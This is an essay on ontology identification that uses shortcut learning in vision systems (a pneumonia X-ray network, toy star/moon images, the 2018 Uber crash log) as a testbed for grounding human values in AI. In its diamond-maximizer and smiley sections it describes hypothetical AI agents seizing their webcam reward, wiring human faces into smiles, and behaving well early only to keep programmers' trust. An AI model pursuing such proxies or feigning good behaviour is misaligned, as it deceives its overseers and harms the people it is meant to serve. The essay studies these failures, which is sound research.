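# Failures to learn visual concepts as a testbed for grounding human values in AI

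## What ontology identification is and what would make vision a fair test of it

Ontology identification is the problem of tying an AI system's goal to the right things in the system's own model of the world, and keeping it tied to them when that model changes. "Ontology" here means the kinds of things and properties that a system uses to represent the world. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists, and Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes the two senses. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and much of the writing on it consists of thought experiments. Computer vision might provide a more concrete testbed, because image classifiers often learn something other than what their makers meant, and researchers can measure how far off they are. People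 could use this easier problem to try out and score methods for the harder one.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained one such classifier, a neural network, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new X-rays from the same two systems, its AUC was 0.931. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, the AUC fell to 0.815.

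Part of the high score came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861. X-rays contain many signs of their origin, including a metal token technicians place in the corner of the picture. A separate network the team trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images from the two hospital systems. Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

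Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation. They drew up sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on patients from those systems and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough, since that set held just 39 cases of pneumonia, but a gap of that size is not noise. The network relied more on which hospital a patient came from when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia.

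Some AI developers tell their models to look after people. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want the model to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as to the user's immediate interests. OpenAI's equivalent document has listed harm minimization and care among its five values since October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. If training left such a model with an internal concept of flourishing that actually tracked something related, such as whether the user sounds pleased, most conversations would still look fine. The hospital error came to light because there were X-rays from Indiana and a record of which ones showed signs of pneumonia. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who is flourishing, and Askell and colleagues write that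 by good values they do not mean a fixed set of "correct" ones.

The X-ray network is worth studying because its error may be of the same kind, and someone can catch it there.

### Labels, shortcuts and misgrounding

The pneumonia network was trained by supervised learning. People supply labelled examples (this image shows pneumonia, that one does not), and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. The system ends up with a concept, which is a rule that sorts things into those that count and those that do not. The intended concept is the rule that the designers or labellers had in mind. Only the labels connect the training procedure to the intended concept.

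Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network classified new images with the same layout almost perfectly, but when the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations. A person would have gone by shape. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would have worked too. Nobody could tell from the training images alone which of the three rules (location, shape or pixel count) the experimenters wanted.

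Location is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended concept. Grass is another shortcut in the networks Geirhos and colleagues describe, which recognise cows in pastures but miss a cow on a beach. Misgrounding occurs when a system's internal concept tracks something in the world other than the intended concept. The cases on which the two concepts disagree make up the concept gap. For a cow detector that has learned grass, the gap contains the cow on the beach and the empty meadow. The gap may do no harm for years if such cases never turn up, but it starts to matter under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it receives later, as when the X-rays start arriving from Indiana.

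Measuring a concept gap requires scoring the system's output against ground truth, a correct answer obtained independently of the system. Labels are easily confused with ground truth. A network could match the Mount Sinai labels perfectly and still be wrong about which patients had pneumonia. Those labels came from software that read radiologists' written reports and marked an image positive whenever the radiologist had raised pneumonia as a possibility, which some radiologists do more readily than others. Nor can an X-ray alone establish the diagnosis, since doctors also consider the patient's symptoms.

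Networks have continued to learn shortcuts since 2018. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. The networks reached 81.6% accuracy on scans that had been through a routine preparation step, which deletes everything outside the brain. The team then reduced the scans to two tones, which removed the texture of the tissue, and at the best setting accuracy stayed at 81.6%. The networks were relying heavily on the outline of the brain that the deletion had created. Alzheimer's does shrink the brain, so the link between outline and disease is not purely accidental, and whether the outline counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers intended. Tests in 2026 with *RoentMod*, a tool for editing chest X-rays,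 showed a similar problem in existing models. Adding the signs of one disease to a clear image raised the models' scores for other diseases. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from the same year, lists shortcuts in language models as well. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues.

### The diamond maximizer

Unlike a classifier, which only sorts inputs, the systems that worry alignment researchers act on a model of the world that they build and revise themselves. *Ontology identification*, a technical tutorial, defines the problem as loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways that its developers did not foresee. Pärnpuu gives a similar example in people: a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible commands it loses her faith but still wants to help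 them. She has to find a new basis for that goal in her changed view of the world.

The standard illustration for machines comes from *Diamond maximizer*, in which Yudkowsky (2015) asked for the design of an agent that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of its number of neutrons. Yudkowsky chose diamond because this definition is crisp. Human values are complicated, and the thought experiment replaces them with something simpler to see which difficulties remain. Even a complete solution for diamond would therefore not settle what is good for people.

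Even so, the goal is hard to write down. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* (Arbital is a wiki that Yudkowsky started) illustrates the difficulty with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its inputs, favours the ones that have predicted those inputs well, and acts to maximize a reward that arrives as one of the inputs. The article then replaces the reward with diamonds and gives the agent a webcam. Each program outputs predicted webcam data, and that output is the only part of the program whose meaning anyone knows. A program may well contain an atom-by-atom model of the room. But the programs are arbitrary and each stores things in its own way, so there is no general rule for getting from their inner workings to the count of carbon atoms that the goal depends on.

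If the agent is instead rewarded for something people can observe, such as webcam pictures of diamonds, it will produce pictures. It can do this by taking control of the webcam, without making a single diamond. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had made the same complaint about reward signals in general, because the builders care about changes in the environment and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

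Suppose instead that the programmers fix the format of the model in advance. They know chemistry but no nuclear physics, so every hypothesis open to the agent is a universe of indivisible atoms. Each carbon atom is a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is then easy to state as a count of the type-6 tokens bonded to exactly four other type-6 tokens. But atoms in the real universe have parts, and the agent gets experimental results that no simple universe of indivisible atoms would produce. A human chemist would conclude that carbon atoms had nuclei with six protons all along, and would carry on making diamonds. The agent has no hypotheses that include protons. The simplest universe it can find that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam.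 Its goal now concerns the carbon outside that imaginary computer, and it is unclear what the agent would do about this.

If the agent can adopt nuclear physics, it no longer needs the imaginary computer, but its new model has no type-6 tokens, so a goal that counts them refers to nothing in the model. A person or procedure has to redefine "type-6 token" as "nucleus with six protons". This is the utility rebinding problem, where "utility" means the quantity that the agent maximizes. De Blanc calls the agent's situation an ontological crisis.

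Rebinding can also force decisions that the old goal did not require. A chemist who has never heard of neutrons knows one kind of carbon, but nuclear physics distinguishes several. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the common kind, so it weighs more, but it forms the same bonds. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond includes carbon-14 by stipulation. A definition from before nuclear physics would have left this open, much as the everyday word "person" leaves it unclear whether chimpanzees count. Arbital predicts that, long before any revolution in physics, an agent would find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and that this alone would be enough to break the link.

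For very small worlds de Blanc had a procedure. If U₀ scores the states of the old model, find a map φ that sends each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over old states t, and let the new score be the average:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

The procedure chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see. De Blanc tried it on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent starts with a model in which the corridor has four locations, then discovers that there are five. The best map out of ten runs sent the new right end to the old right end and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old middle locations. The agent still heads for the right-hand end, which is what most people would want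 it to do. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it becomes unworkable for large models.

More recent work establishes when a translation must exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents whose models predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent's variable must meet two conditions to be guaranteed to be a function of the other's, whatever the other's model looks like inside. Given the variable, the separate parts of the observation must carry no further information about each other, and each part alone must be enough to work the variable out. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because it can be worked out from any chunk of the gas and, once it is known, the details of one chunk give no information about the next. The second condition is necessary because the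 other agent could use any one part of the observation as its hidden variable, and the first agent's variable would then have to be recoverable from that part alone. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions do. The proof does not show whether welfare comes close to meeting them. Still, Wentworth and Lorell point out that people and neural networks already seem to converge on many of the same concepts in practice, which is some reason to think that the diamond story makes the problem look worse than it is.

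A comment beneath the Arbital article goes further and calls the problem an artifact of the diamond example. The commenter argues that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model, which nobody would try with a real value. On this view, an agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same kind of learning to find the programmers again after its model of physics changes. The commenter grants that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the outside world.

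The objection seems right about hand-written definitions, but it moves the difficulty into the learning. An agent that learns its concepts from examples has to learn the ones people meant, which the pneumonia network did not quite do. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses systems that would learn what to value from labelled training data, as image classifiers learn their categories. Agents can also fail in a similar way to classifiers. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations even though their designers specified the right one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) attributes such failures to features of the training environment that merely happened to correlate with reward, which in vision are called shortcuts.

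### Six properties of a fair test

This resemblance alone is not enough reason to trust the results. A method might repair a bird classifier only because the bird problem was easier in some way that matters. The six properties below help check for this. Some (ambiguous labels, something that optimizes, and a model that changes) make a test hard in the way that the real problem is hard. The rest let experimenters measure whether a method worked. Evaluative concepts, which involve a judgement of good or bad, such as harm or welfare, may lack these measurement properties, so the properties that make a test convenient can also make it unfair.

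1. Several concepts fit the same training labels. Shape, size and location all separate the training stars from the training moons. Without this ambiguity there is no plausible wrong concept for the system to learn. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term "unidentifiability" for it and draws the parallel between classifiers and learned goals. Taylor (2016) lists a related research topic, training systems to notice and report the cases that their training data leave undecided.

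2. Ground truth exists for scoring. Whoever generated the drawings knows which are stars, whatever the network outputs.

3. Experimenters can withhold that truth from the method under test. They might lock away every drawing with a star in a moon's corner until the method has committed itself to a rule. A method that needs the answers in order to work is of little use where nobody has them, which is the situation in a puzzle about a diamond in a vault from the Alignment Research Center, or ARC.

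4. Something optimizes for the learned concept. A program might alter a drawing pixel by pixel until the network's "star" score is as high as it will go. Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on a learned concept, and a network that only sorts the drawings people hand it exerts none. The diamond maximizer exerts a great deal, which is how it arrives at the webcam.

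5. The system's ontology changes after the concept is fixed. De Blanc's agent already has its goal when it learns of the fifth location. This is more than distribution shift: the Indiana X-rays were new images, but the network that read them represented the world just as it had before.

6. Competent people agree where the boundary lies. Anyone can sort the stars from the moons and get the same two piles, while radiologists differ over when a shadow is worth reporting as possible pneumonia. Agreement is a separate matter from ground truth in the scoring sense, because an experimenter can always settle a disputed case by decree. The score then measures how well a method matches the decree.

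## A smile detector as a definition of happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed using something like an image classifier to tell machines what human welfare is, well before such classifiers worked reliably. He expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and far more intelligent ones soon after. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for the loopholes. He thought it would be safer to control what the machine finds rewarding.

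Hibbard proposed that people first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire" the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. These machines would use reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get more of a reward signal. The learned recogniser would supply the reward, so human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future happiness and take account of health and wealth. He warned against reducing these considerations to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

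Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a happiness recogniser as well as people do. Giving people a euphoric drug would satisfy it too. The system would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people or drug them. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine does more than react to immediate rewards. It builds a model of the world, which would connect human happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared this to babies, who start out valuing touch, warmth and milk, and end up loving their mothers. He also valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The analogy makes it plausible that simple rewards can grow into richer values, but it doesn't show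 that they always will, since some people who started with the same simple rewards do take euphoric drugs.

In a book chapter he was drafting in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" and suggested that Hibbard's AI might tile the galaxy with them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

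This objection can be answered from the 2001 design, in which the recogniser is trained early and then frozen while the rest of the AI goes on learning. The AI could know everything about people and smileys, and the frozen recogniser could still give both a high score. Nothing in the design uses the AI's later knowledge to update the recogniser, which sets the reward.

By then, Hibbard had replaced the freezing with two layers of learning in his 2004 paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. People's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness defined this way would reinforce the rest of its behaviour. Yudkowsky (2006), in an email, saw no relevant difference, because tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could now replace the smileys. Hibbard (2006) answered that people broadly agree about how to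 classify things, and nobody thinks that a molecular smiley is a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

### Why labels alone never fix the concept

Yudkowsky's fullest reply came two years later in *Magical Categories* (2008). He had no doubt that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person. Any program can do that, since the two images contain different pixels. But to classify them, somebody or something has to decide which differences count, and a picture contains no extra bit that marks it as a positive example.

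A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

If images had only three pixels, there would be 8 possible images and 2^8 = 256 concepts. Each labelled image rules out exactly half of the remaining concepts, so 8 concepts remain after five labels. Four of those concepts include any given unlabelled image, and four exclude it. The same holds at full size, where n labelled images leave 2^(2^65,536 − n) concepts, half of which include any given unlabelled image. A learner with no preference among the remaining concepts could only guess about unlabelled images, and would need a label for every possible image to identify the right concept.

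Real learners do better because they have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some concepts that fit the data over others. The network that sorted stars from moons by location had one, and so would a person who sorted them by shape. The count proves that a learner needs something besides the labels to pick out the right concept. It was not meant to prove that learners must fail, since Yudkowsky calls supervised learning "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

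Some sixteen years later, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected in a comment under the essay that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive biases, and that the counting argument against good generalization was wrong or at least irrelevant. Turner is right that we can't infer from the count how often learners go wrong, since it applies just as much to cats as to smiles, and cat detectors work. We have to find out by experiment, one kind of concept at a time, whether a network's preferences resemble those of the people who labelled its data.

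Yudkowsky expects trouble with smiles in particular because what counts as a smile depends on what the concept is for. Suppose the training set has smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The AI later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. One concept that fits the training set counts the smileys as smiles and another doesn't, and no example in the set distinguishes between the two concepts. (HappyFaces, a later set of captioned face images, includes this sort of ambiguity on purpose.) Hibbard rejected the smileys at once, and Yudkowsky thinks this was because he knew what he wanted the AI to do. Someone with a different purpose, such as sorting artworks, might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

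If that is correct, the boundary of "smile" depends on the user's values, including some that the user has never had to apply. New technology keeps producing cases that nobody considered when labelling the old ones, as life support did with Terri Schiavo. Yudkowsky accuses Hibbard of underestimating how complicated his own concept was because making the judgement took him no visible effort. The essay's title is his name for the mistake of treating a simple word as if it would bring all the required behaviour with it.

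### Tanks and clouds

*Magical Categories* illustrates the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies all of another 100 photographs that the researchers had held back. The Pentagon tries the network on its own pictures and finds that it does no better than chance. The network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, because the tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

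Yudkowsky says he never found a source for this story and calls it a parable that may or may not be fact. It almost certainly didn't happen. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict one another. In some, the network tells American tanks from Russian ones. In others, it has learned the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took the pictures of tanks in the morning and those of the empty range in the afternoon. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that had come out at different brightnesses. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story to the 1960s, when Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference whether some early research had this kind of problem. The researchers had put their data together in a way that avoided it.

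A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the photos, has a real source, but the experimenters trained a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. The pneumonia network is a better example than either because it made the same kind of mistake by accident, and Zech and colleagues measured it.

The tank story still helps with Hibbard's charge of stupidity. In his email, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who wanted a cloud detector and used the same photographs with the same labels. With a slightly different learning algorithm, their network might have learned to find tanks, and they would have complained that it was too stupid to notice the weather. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have made the original mistake if given the original examples. That is too strong as a general claim, since a bigger network may have a different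 inductive bias, but size alone does not favor learning tanks over weather.

### Knowing a value and pursuing it

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI makes no classification errors and learns a concept of "smile" that covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it has the technology, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and copy it. Hibbard would have labelled each of those faces a smile, so they all fall under the concept.

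The dispute contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that the machine will learn the wrong concept, such as a concept of smiling that includes molecular smileys. The other is that the machine may learn the right concept and still pursue the smiles that earned it reward. Such a machine could understand human happiness very well and predict that the wired faces would horrify people, without this changing what it does.

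Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made much the same distinction in a comment under the essay. He thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not accidentally turn the world into happy faces by confusing them with happy people. It might still do so if happy faces were its goal. Hibbard's 2006 replies answer the worry about confusion fairly well, but they don't resolve the worry about goals, because a machine's ability to classify as people do doesn't determine what it will try to bring about.

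Hibbard came to accept something close to the second claim. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) concedes that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but now considered it moot. In this version the AI may recognise life satisfaction perfectly well, but people also care about how they come to be satisfied, and the reward leaves that out.

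Image classifiers can provide good evidence about the first claim but very little about the second. A network that reads X-rays has no goal that could differ from what it knows. To test the second claim, researchers need a system that acts, or at least one that searches for whatever scores highest, such as a program that generates the face a detector rates most highly.

Good behaviour is also harder to interpret in a system that acts. One commenter on *Magical Categories* pointed out that an AI could get only a trivial number of smiles by pleasing its programmers, compared with the number it could manufacture later. An AI that worked this out would behave well early on mainly to keep the programmers' trust. A pneumonia detector's results on test images don't raise this problem, because the detector isn't trying to gain anyone's trust.

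### What language models changed

Turner also asked a language model about the molecular smileys, and it answered correctly, as he expected. Such models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains far more information about what people mean by "smile" than a list of positive and negative pictures does. *Magical Categories* has been on the public web since 2008, so a model may well have seen this example along with its answer. But language models handle so many ordinary and invented cases sensibly that memorising one essay can't be the main explanation.

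In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should change people's minds. He directed the argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger worked, and his evidence was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. The argument concerns a step between understanding human values and caring about them, which MIRI called value identification. This means producing a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as reliably as a person would. Someone could then, at least in principle, give that function to a machine as its goal. An AI that merely understood human values wouldn't provide this, because it might lie or refuse to answer. GPT-4 does answer, and Barnett judged that its answers were approaching those of an average human. He did not claim that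 GPT-4 cares about human values, or accuse MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand them.

Barnett collected passages in which MIRI's researchers had treated this step as hard. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, because the order left out everything else Mickey cared about. Barnett noted that GPT-4 generally does what its users mean. He guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they became extremely powerful, too late for that ability to be useful. Bensinger had already acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee language skills like GPT-4's arriving so early.

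Yudkowsky replied to the post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's *preferences*, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but they were never the main obstacle. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said he was not making the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

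Soares addressed the step in between more closely. He thought GPT-4's answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a woman in labour needs a lift and the car has a flat tyre, were little evidence about the difficult part, which is finding concepts that remain good when something powerful optimizes for them. He didn't think ordinary people could write those concepts down directly either. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with the idea of pointing them at what people would want after careful reflection. He said this would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

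Bensinger asked how anyone would use a model's skill with language to make a superintelligence safe. Another commenter replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. As a third commenter explained, the comparison is a little unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model can be part of the system and work from the same information.

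The evidence from language models counts heavily against the first claim as it applies to smiles. A learner with enough human text does seem to acquire roughly the concept people have, and it excludes the molecular smileys even though nobody labelled them. Hibbard's prediction about consensus looks better now than it did in 2008. Soares's objection limits this conclusion, because sorting the cases people think of is a weaker test than holding up against a search for cases they haven't thought of. A reader who reviewed Barnett's post at the start of 2025 described the change in similarly modest terms, saying that in 2007 the community had thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely and in a convenient form, and that by 2023 a language model had done it.

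The evidence on the second claim is weaker, though it isn't zero. Looking back a year later, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behavior. He said that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, whereas the machines in older thought experiments pursued a flawed goal to its literal extreme. He went further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he allowed that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but found this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training generalized well. Another commenter asked the sceptics what they knew about GPT-4's internals that showed it was predicting human preferences and not acting on them, but nobody in the exchange had a measurement that could settle the question.

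## The pedestrian an Uber test car did not recognise

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Unlike the machines Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about, which nobody had built, this car acted on its classifications and logged them.

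The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used that log to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting.

### What the car took Herzberg for

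The driving system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the system had already detected it, and from the typical goal of its class. A vehicle's typical goal, for example, was to keep going along its lane. The system assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

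Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its tracking history and treated it as something new. With Herzberg this happened again and again.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the car's way |
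| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
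| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way; too late to steer around |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

Herzberg was crossing towards the car's lane the whole time, and a list of her positions would have shown this, but the system discarded the list each time it reclassified her. When a classification lasted long enough for a new list to begin, the system combined those few positions with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's.

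The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could check that the danger was real or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

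By then the car could not have stopped in time within its braking limit of 7 m/s². A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 43.2 mph that comes to about 27 metres, and only about 22 metres remained. When full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was supposed to sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car lost a little speed in the last second and a half because it had begun slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

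### Whether the car could conceive of a jaywalker

In November 2019, NBC News quoted an NTSB document as saying that the car could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk (McCausland, 2019). Fortune (2019), which also drew on the NTSB's documents, wrote that Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

The NTSB's own wording encouraged this reading. One sentence in its final report says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the design did not consider jaywalkers. But the passages explaining how the software worked describe a narrower fault. According to the final report and the NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal. It could still predict their path from their measured velocity, even across the middle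 of a block, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The final report's analysis also says that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but had no jaywalking goal to assign to them.

So the car could have predicted Herzberg's path if its classifier had consistently recognised her. It is less clear why it didn't. If the classifier relied on a nearby crosswalk to identify people, the crosswalk was a shortcut, like the grass in the cow photographs. The bicycle or the darkness might also have contributed to the failure. Beyond the sentence about the crosswalk, the NTSB says little more than that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

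People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators said they encountered jaywalkers on the road. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The intended concept of a pedestrian included someone crossing in the middle of a block, but the engineers had not included that case in the software's list of goals.

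### The operator and the missing safeguards

The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the operator, not on the software's concept of a pedestrian. It gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her less hard.

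The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

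The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the emergency braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

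An attentive operator or working emergency brakes might have prevented the crash, leaving the misclassification recorded only in a test log. We can't infer from one crash how often such errors kill people. But the log is unusually good evidence of how a concept gap leads to harm in a system that acts. The classifier's errors led to wrong predictions, which did not indicate a need to slow down.

### Writing down what a pedestrian is

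Engineers usually specify what a component must do before they build it. A detector trained on labelled photographs has no such specification, because it learns the concept from the examples. In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) looked for a partial specification of "pedestrian" and tested whether it improved detectors.

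WordNet, a database of English word meanings, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot". Herzberg fits this definition. A person in a wheelchair doesn't, although a car must stop for both. Barzamini and colleagues also object that the definition excludes people riding bicycles, whom Uber's system deliberately put in a separate class. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on what the class is for. A car should avoid hitting people whether they are riding or walking, but it needs the distinction to predict where they will go, because a cyclist usually follows the lane and someone pushing a bicycle across the road does not.

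The team then tried to build a fuller description automatically. They searched the Google Books collection for words that appear within a few words of "pedestrian", which gave 1,329 terms, and initial filtering reduced these to 265. They then used word vectors, which place words with similar contexts close together, to keep only the terms most similar to "pedestrian". This left 135, including "wheelchair", "blind" and "jaywalking", the last of which was the behaviour missing from Uber's list of goals.

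Turning the terms into rules worked less well. A program sorted them by part of speech into things a pedestrian has, does or is, and produced sensible rules such as "pedestrian does jaywalking" alongside odd ones such as "pedestrian has-a motorist". The team checked the rules with six classifiers trained on word associations from dictionaries and a knowledge graph, which accepted between 54% and 77% of them. But a word such as "collision" can be associated with pedestrians without helping to define what a pedestrian is, so this check could not show that the rules were a good definition.

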